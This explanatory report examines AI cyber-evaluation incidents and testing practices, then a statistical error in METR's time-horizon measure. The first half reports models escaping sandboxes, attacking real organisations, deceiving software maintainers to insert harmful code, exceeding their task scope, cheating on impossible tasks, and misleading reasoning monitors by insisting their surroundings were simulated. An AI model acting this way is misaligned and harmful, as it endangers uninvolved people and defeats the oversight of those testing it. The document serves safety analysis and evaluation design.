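It also matters where a connection test starts. In the incident with the software package, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet on its 30th action, using credentials it had found during the exercise. A test from the model's first machine, without those credentials, might have failed to connect and falsely reassured the evaluator. Anthropic says that carefully validating *all* internet access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

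The table compares four checks. The last column covers cases like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, where the model used a previously unknown flaw to create a way out.

| Check | Model's own machine is online | Another machine in the exercise is online | Model breaks out through an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the settings | Only if they are complete and in force | Only if they cover that machine | No |
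| Connection test from the model's machine | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Connection test from every machine | Yes, for the routes tested | Yes, for the routes tested | No |
| Live monitoring of outgoing traffic | Yes, once the model connects | Yes, if it covers that machine | Yes, if the traffic passes a monitored point |

One successful test isn't enough for a whole series of runs. Irregular says it often changes the parameters between experiments, and any such change could open a connection.

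### Rare incidents and little time

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. They usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of turns. The first set of records that Anthropic searched had six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500.

Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find something so rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 1% chance of including an incident, and a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Many batches would contain no incident, so a team could read every transcript in a batch of 5,000 and find nothing wrong even though the network was open.

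In its August post on security, Anthropic acknowledges it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of those 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the automated reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident.

However, harmful runs were much rarer than runs with an open connection, so reviewers who looked only for harmful behaviour would have missed the fault in most affected runs. If every run of a scenario used the same network settings, every run had the fault, and a single connection test would have found it.

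Time was also short. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on at least two models, one due for release and one for comparison. A 34-hour run takes up about half to 70% of that time. Lahav cited time pressure when he discussed the error, according to EconoTimes. The deadline explains why nobody read everything, but it does less to explain why there was no automatic connection test, which could run in seconds.

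Irregular adds that ordinary security monitors don't work well on hacking tests. They look for signs of an attack, but the model is supposed to attack something in these tests, so most existing tools flag many legitimate actions. This is a serious problem when a test needs internet access. Monitoring is simpler when the network is supposed to be closed, because almost any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop the run, whatever the model is doing.

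Such an alarm could also have come well before the damage. Irregular is right that the damage often came late, but here the first warning sign came at action 30, when Mythos 5 reached the internet. It didn't publish the software package until about action 1,400.

### What the retrospective scans found and missed

Anthropic's first search covered the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents to search the records, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems.

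The January case was the oldest of the four and the last that Anthropic found. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have revealed it, because its transcript wasn't among them. Reviewing that many transcripts was an impressive effort, but it didn't show that the list was complete.

In September, Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

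This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, because Anthropic no longer had to guess which tests could have been online. Finding the four known incidents again is only a limited check on the scan's accuracy, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many a scan misses. The result also does not rule out less serious cases. An earlier review of Anthropic's internal evaluations had found several faulty sandbox settings that models had used, although none led to damage outside the sandbox.

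A transcript can also mislead its reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A record of network traffic shows where the data went regardless of what the model wrote.

Other companies have given fewer details of their searches. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic counted runs instead, so the two figures can't be compared.

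### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had asked all these organisations to commit to the practices and said it was following them itself. Anthropic acknowledged that until then it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

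Cyber evaluations should now run without internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

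Before a test, the model itself should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out, and it must stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the attempt closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This can reveal more than a connection test, because the model might find a flaw that nobody knew about. But a failed attempt doesn't prove that a later model, or the same model in a longer run, would also fail.

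The tester should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because this affects safety as well as fair scoring. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching the intended target. Running a reference solution shortly before the test would show whether the target was available.

The prompt should specify which targets and actions are allowed, and express limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified where the model could and couldn't search for the flag.

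An experiment suggests that instructions help, but become less effective as the model takes more turns. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its turns separated the reminder from the action. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These replays began after the model had already committed to a harmful plan, so a clear limit in the original prompt might have worked better. Even so, one sentence can't be relied on to control a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

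The last practice is live monitoring, in which a program checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside that scope, the program ends the run and alerts a person.

The practices don't require anyone other than the tester to verify the sandbox, and they don't name a person who must approve the start of a test. A tester who misunderstands what the customer wants could therefore verify the wrong setup. The customer could reduce this risk by running its own connection test or asking for the tester's results. Irregular is also setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment.

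US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about approval more directly in a letter to Meta on 7 August. She asked whether the teams involved had followed all internal review procedures, whether the task was known to be solvable, and whether staff had watched the test live. She also asked who at Meta could authorise a test with reduced safeguards. Meta's answers would show whether someone had signed off on the faulty setup or no sign-off was required.

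### Was the setup or the model at fault?

Anthropic changed its answer to this question within six weeks. On 30 July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had received false information about their environment and had treated real systems as part of the exercise.

By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, and on 9 September it set out the evidence. It now described two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

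In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown, one at a time, the computer outputs that the model had seen during the incident. They judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but the earlier part of the run affected how it read them.

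Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Mistaken belief alone therefore doesn't explain what the model did, although edited replays can't reproduce the original situation exactly.

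Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic first saw this as an encouraging sign, but in most replays the model continued its attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Irregular and the other developers put more weight on the setup. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Engadget, Google told The Wall Street Journal that it didn't consider its incidents misalignment because the model stopped once it realised what it had done. Anthropic's replays are a reason for caution here, since a model that stops once may not stop the next time. Google also thought the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because the companies had suffered no harm. Irregular says its main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model because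 most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site, but that argument addresses the models' abilities more than their judgement.

All these companies have an interest in how the public divides the blame, but the two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Irregular says that in its main scenario, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation even though the connection was open. The open connection made the incidents possible, and the models' behaviour determined how often they happened and how much damage they did. An evaluator can check for an open connection before a run, but how the models will behave is partly what the evaluation is meant to find out.

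### METR's investigation and Irregular's white paper

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. If the eight weeks began around the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November.

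METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how the company uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation should cover, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the model's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and what in its training or deployment led to the behaviour. This could test Anthropic's revised explanation. The investigation would also need to examine Irregular's records to find out why the connection was open and whether anyone had approved it.

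In August, Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access. OpenAI said it would take part. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular had given few details of its repairs. On 3 November, EconoTimes reported that the white paper still had no publication date, and it doesn't appear to have come out since.

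## What if the approved design is itself wrong or out of date?

In Irregular's tests, the prompt ruled out internet access but the network provided it, so comparing the two would have exposed the fault. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an accident in July 2026 that no such comparison would have caught. It had decided to give the models internet access, its configuration allowed this, and the connection worked, so a reviewer who checked the setup against its specification would have approved it.

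### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for models to break into, with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse.

In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, a model deceived strangers to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own.

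| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. A fresh sandbox for each run can't remove anything an earlier run has put online. An open internet connection can therefore distort scores as well as endanger outsiders.

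The institute's account includes three faults in the setup. Some prompts misled the agent about whether it could solve the task legitimately. The prompts also did not forbid certain conduct, and the decision to allow internet access was made when models were less capable.

### Prompts that hid the intended solution

In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, although a legitimate solution existed. UK AISI mentions other runs in which the agent "had the necessary instructions to solve the task as intended", which suggests that the faulty prompts left some of those instructions out.

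Only some runs had the error, so a reviewer could have read one prompt and found nothing wrong. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reproduces an example with placeholders such as "$HOSTNAME1" in place of the targets' names. If a program fills in these placeholders before each run, the reviewer has to read the finished prompts as well as the template.

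The institute cautions that the bad prompts don't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. Comparing how often models went out of scope with each kind of prompt could give an estimate of the bad prompts' effect, but it would be rough because only ten runs were affected and some of them may be linked.

In August, the institute said it intended to have METR conduct an outside review of the incident, which may reveal more. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for this purpose. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings.

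### The solvability check

The institute promised, among other changes, to add checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route leads to a solution. The most direct check is to run a reference solution under the conditions the model will face, with the same prompt, tools and network. Task authors often run their solutions on their own machines with their own access rights, which shows only that the solutions work for them.

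Suppose an agent works on one machine, and a shop's sales database is on another, called archive. The prompt names archive, gives the database's location and asks for the total sales in March. The reference solution connects to archive, adds up the March sales and prints 4,310, which matches the answer key, so the scorer accepts it. A reviewer who compares the code with the prompt has no reason to object.

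However, the author ran the solution from an administrator's account, and the agent's account isn't allowed to open the database. The reviewer starts the sandbox with the real configuration, runs the solution through the agent's own command tool, and gets "permission denied". Without this check, every model that respected the restriction would have failed, and the evaluator might have concluded that the models couldn't query a database. A more persistent model might have looked for a way around the restriction.

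The author corrects the permission and the solution passes. Suppose the author then accidentally deletes the machine's name from the prompt. The solution still passes because its code contains the name, but a model would have to search for the right machine. The institute's faulty prompts could have passed a solvability check if the reference solution already contained whatever the prompts left out. To prevent this, the solution should take names, addresses and passwords from the finished prompt, or find them inside the sandbox as the model would have to. Alternatively, a person who hasn't seen the solution can attempt the task from the prompt, as METR's testers did.

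Reference solutions are also useful after a run. NIST found that its AI system for reviewing transcripts spotted shortcuts more reliably when it had information about the intended solutions. NIST suggests that developers distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format, perhaps only on request, to keep them out of training data and out of a model's reach during a test.

Passing the check shows that at least one legitimate route exists, but not that a model will find it or choose it over others.

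### Conduct that the prompts didn't forbid

The prompts instructed the models to compromise simulated networks and retrieve a flag, but didn't specify what was off limits on the internet. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Inside AI Policy that the models' conduct was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition. This was a specification error, so a reviewer who compared the prompts with the test's design would have found them consistent, because the design didn't set limits on internet activity either.

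A reviewer could have found the gap by listing the ways a capable and unscrupulous attacker might pursue the same goal with the same tools. The list would probably have included manipulating people, which the institute's technical report calls a recognised part of cyber tradecraft. The prompt should make clear whether the model may use each method. The institute hadn't thought such instructions necessary, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow written principles of conduct.

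Järviniemi and colleagues later tested how well that training held up. They resumed Mythos 5's task just before a harmful step, using a summary of its earlier work and a simulator in place of the internet. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, the model went ahead in every sample. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25.

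The explicit order therefore worked far better than the evidence, much like the reminders in Anthropic's replays, but it still failed 12% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues note that evaluators would usually put such limits in the prompt rather than in a summary, so the failure rate might differ in practice.

A model's correct answers about the rules are poor evidence that it will follow them, so asking it beforehand whether an action would be acceptable is not a reliable check. In the same experiments, six of the seven models often carried out attacks that they said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

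Running the model in simulation first is a better check. The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and measured whether eight models would attack people unconnected with the task. An evaluator could run a similar test before giving a new model access to anything real. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so the results would still need careful interpretation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

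### An approval that had expired

Better models can make an approval out of date, just as changes to outside websites can. UK AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Testing the setup on other models might not have revealed the danger. The five other models in the exercise completed 44 runs without any reported out-of-scope action. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 7%, while Mythos 5's rate was 21%. An approval based on tests of one model should therefore name that model and lapse when a more capable one arrives.

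It should also lapse after a warning. On 21 July, four days before the harmful behaviour began, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The article describes an earlier cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This caused no damage, and the institute strengthened its security. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, also on 21 July.

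These warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and four days is a short time to change a testing programme. But the institute's own alert must have come before the article about it. A rule suspending approval for internet access after such an alert would have required someone to decide again whether to allow it.

The same article shows why a reviewer needs to look at more than how often models break rules. Every model the institute analysed attempted to cheat some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable. A reviewer who tracked only that rate would have had no reason to withdraw the approval, even though a more capable model can do more damage once it goes out of scope.

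Reviewers of the decision could also have asked whether the models needed so much access. The institute allowed it because it wanted to imitate the conditions of a real attacker and let agents download tools. A read-only copy of the necessary software inside the sandbox would usually be enough to provide the tools. Limiting the model to a list of approved websites would be less safe, because a model can post to many of the sites it downloads from. GitHub, for example, is a common source of tools, and the most serious conduct took place there.

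The open connection was also more dangerous because the classifiers were off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given this combination. If different people approve the network and the safeguards, one of them has to consider the two together. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

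### Changes at the institute

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten network controls, use live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, and reassess how it designs evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of treating it as the default. Nobody has to sign off on a default, so there may be no recorded decision for reviewers to reconsider.

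The institute also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the institute had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when it published its technical report in August.

On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described these changes as the first phase of work that also covers how staff make decisions about risk during evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds the principle that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

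### The setup error in Zero Energy

By November, the institute was testing models without internet access on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range simulates a company's well-defended network, and the model has to gain control of the part used for research. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

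Both Astra models had an advantage the institute hadn't intended. They were supposed to start outside the protected network and break into its outer machines first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the technical report's explanation that a misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside. The model could then reach internal servers directly, although it still had no passwords.

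The error was in place by 10 November, when the institute began testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) reports that the institute's review had missed it. Press accounts don't specify who found it, or whether they found it during the runs or afterwards.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, had also reviewed the network's design and found no complete route to the target. That review could have been correct, because a router can be configured differently from a sound design. The Zero Energy setup differed from what the institute intended, whereas the July setup had matched intentions that were themselves wrong.

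The institute had chosen not to plant a way in, so there was no reference solution to run and a solvability check wouldn't have helped. A reviewer would have needed to try connections that should fail, including disguised ones, because the route worked only for disguised connections.

The institute kept the results but qualified them. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes its statement that the models had unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The runs are good evidence that the models can take over such a network from the inside without passwords, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version, it had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between the models is less affected.

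The institute knowingly chose other conditions that limited the result. It had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows security feature, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network had no security staff to respond to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. An approver can weigh a known exception, such as turning off Credential Guard, before the test begins, but can only qualify the result after an error like the one in the router.

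The next version of Zero Energy will correct the router and test models from starting positions outside and inside the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so repeating its 12 runs from outside would cost roughly $2,000 in model use.

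## Does publishing analysis code get its errors found?

Errors can also enter after the runs, in the code that turns individual results into a published figure. One such error affected METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of progress in AI agents, for about a year. METR had put the code online and many outsiders studied the measure closely, but there is no public record of any of them reporting the mistake.

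### The penalty on the slope

METR tests AI models on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes.

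To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use by hand when it gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The program was supposed to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it maximised something else. In a METR note of 20 March, the statistician Alexander Barry explains that the program was looking for the highest value of

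C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and β² is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty deliberately, a practice called regularisation, to stop a curve from following noise in a small dataset. In METR's program it made every curve slightly too shallow. The corrected program still contains the term, but C is now 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

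The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A shallow slope raises a strong model's horizon, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 60 × 9 = 540 minutes. With a slope of 0.9 and the same success rate on one-hour tasks, its horizon is 60 × 9^(1/0.9), or about 689 minutes, which is 28% longer.

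The effect is reversed for a weak model. If the model succeeds on only 10% of one-hour tasks, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.9 reduces its horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. According to Barry, the real penalty also tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong models, which would have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

These figures illustrate the direction of the error and aren't METR's. They also hold success on one-hour tasks fixed, whereas a real fit can move the whole curve. In the strong model's example, the 80% horizon also rises from 135 minutes to 148, but METR's penalty generally lowered 80% horizons.

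### From March 2025 to March 2026

The penalty was probably there from the start. Kwa and colleagues tested how much their forecasts depended on several choices, including a regularisation parameter that they varied between 0.01 and 0.2, so they never turned the penalty off. If this parameter is 1/C, as is common, they tested values of C from 5 to 100. The paper concluded that the fitted trend was "not sensitive" to regularisation, and its printed formula for the curve omitted the penalty.

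So somebody at METR knew in 2025 that the program regularised its curves. Barry calls the penalty a mistake and says pulling the slope towards zero was "not well motivated", but doesn't say whether someone chose it deliberately or left it in by accident.

The sensitivity test also examined the trend across models, not the horizon of any one model. In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour and the tasks went up to around 30 hours, so there were plenty of longer tasks to show where the model began to fail. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. Few tasks were longer than that, so the curve depended less on the results and more on the penalty. A reasonable judgement had gone out of date as models improved, as had the UK AI Security Institute's approval of internet access.

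The 2025 paper linked to a public repository with the code for its figures, so outsiders could have inspected it for about a year before the correction. The paper also thanks 22 people for comments on drafts. Someone who read only the draft could not have discovered the penalty, because the printed formula was correct.

METR had another opportunity in January 2026, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved its tests to new software. To check the move, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes with one and 57 with the other. This was good evidence that changing the software made little difference, but both sets of results presumably went through the same fitting program, with the same penalty.

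The change log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has one line for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Neither the log nor Barry's note records who found the mistake or how. It could have been a METR employee reading the code, an outsider who wrote in, or someone who fitted the curve again and got a different answer. Publishing the code didn't get the mistake found quickly, and we can't tell from this case whether it led to the discovery.

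### What outside analysts were looking for

Most published criticism was about other problems. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which most of that year's progress occurred. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the tasks were unrealistic and that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample. Both criticisms concern the design and data, so a critic can make them without opening the fitting program.

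Other analysts worked directly with the results but replaced METR's curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists several of these re-analyses. In 2025, Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the data well. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which that chance can rise or fall. If an analyst using a different curve gets a different horizon from METR's, the curve is the obvious explanation, so the discrepancy doesn't look like a bug.

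*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) came closer. Gulyas fitted both a logistic curve and a more flexible one for 18 models released up to December 2025. The flexible curve predicted unseen results about 8% better on one measure, and both methods confirmed that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. The published summary compares the two methods but doesn't mention a penalty.

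Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so any error in them carried over. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the point where a model's success curve crosses the human one. That point depends on the slopes of both curves, so a penalty on slopes would distort this measure too.

The error was also easy to overlook because it was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In January, METR (2026) described its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon that month was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. A figure 20% lower would still have been within that range, so a reader who thought the true figure was that low would have had no reason to suspect a bug.

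However, error bars are the wrong standard for checking a program, because they describe how much the horizon might change with other tasks or other runs. Two correct programs that fit the same formula to the same results should agree to several digits, so a 20% difference would be obvious. But someone had to make that comparison, and there is little reward for it. An outsider who confirms METR's number has nothing new to publish, whereas a better curve or a different trend can attract readers.

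Publishing the code and data still helped. Barry included Hamilton's Weibull curve among the alternatives that METR tested after the correction. Outsiders have since examined weaknesses in the measure that matter more than the penalty did.

### Rerunning, reading and rewriting

Rerunning published code confirms that it produces the published figure, but repeats any error. Reading the code may expose an error if the reader recognises it. For example, a line that sets a regularisation strength looks normal in a statistical program and is consistent with the code around it. To see that it is wrong, the reader has to compare the code with the published formula and notice that the formula has no penalty.

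Rewriting means writing a new program from the published description, without looking at the original code, and comparing the two programs' output. Someone who rewrote METR's fit would need the formula, the AI models' results, the times humans took and the rule that reduces the weight of similar tasks. They wouldn't need to suspect that the original code contained a penalty, because the two programs' different answers would show that something was wrong. The fit has only two unknowns for each AI model, so rewriting it is a small job.

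Statisticians in clinical trials routinely check analysis code through independent double programming. Before the trial's results are known, the team writes an analysis plan that defines each outcome and calculation. One programmer then writes the code for the official tables. A second programmer writes a separate program from the same plan and data without seeing the first one's code, and a tool compares the two outputs value by value. The programmers investigate every difference until they can explain it.

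A difference may come from a mistake by either programmer or from an ambiguous plan. Suppose the plan counts side effects "within 30 days of the last dose". If one programmer counts the day of the dose as day 0 and the other as day 1, they will disagree about a patient who fell ill 30 days after it. Someone who read only the first program would probably have accepted its way of counting as reasonable.

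Double programming can nearly double the programming work, so many teams reserve it for the most important results and use code review or simpler checks for the rest. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, recommends reliable software and records of its testing but doesn't require a second program. An organisation that publishes AI evaluations could make a similar choice and write a second program only for its headline figure.

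The second programmer should also use different tools where possible. The Python library scikit-learn adds a penalty to logistic regression by default. Two programmers who both kept this default could independently make the same mistake, and their results would agree. Someone who used R's standard logistic regression function would get no penalty.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers of safety-critical systems proposed running several separately written programs at once and taking a majority vote. The strongest claims for this approach assumed that the programs would fail independently, so that two would rarely fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

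Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

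Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made similar mistakes. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this gives the same answer, but computers round numbers, so some small differences disappear. Like programmers, reviewers can share blind spots, which makes them miss the same errors.

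Programs can fail together even if the programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, while no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as many.

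Supporters of multiple-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that development was less disciplined than in industry, and that 200 tests were too few to remove the mistakes a real project would have caught. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and hadn't claimed that multiple versions were useless. They added that their critics' experiments had also used students. The objections are a good reason not to apply the exact numbers to professional teams, but they are weaker as a defense of the independence assumption, since careful professionals also find some inputs harder than others.

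The experiment is more encouraging for double programming than its reputation suggests. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that a random pair failed together on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed about 98% of either one's failures. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been above 99.9%. A second program is a strong check, but it leaves many more failures undetected than multiplying the error rates implies.

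Double programming also differs from voting because people investigate the disagreements. One disagreement is enough to start a search for the fault, and fixing that fault can prevent failures on many other inputs. AI coding agents now make it much cheaper to write a second program, though copies of one model may misread the specification in the same way.

### Correct programs for the wrong formula

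Every student in the experiment worked from the same specification. If it had contained the wrong condition for launching an interceptor, 27 programs that followed it correctly would have given the same wrong answer. METR's formula could have a similar problem, because two people who program it correctly will reproduce any fault in the formula.

The formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time increases, so each tenfold increase in a task's length should make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from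 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by repeatedly leaving out about a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. Both their statistical models did better than a version of METR's straight-line fit on all 12 measures. The biggest improvements were for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

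They also found a problem with the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. If it were true, an AI model would get the same result in every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. METR partly accounts for this in its error bars by also resampling whole tasks, but a second programmer who followed the basic formula would repeat the assumption.

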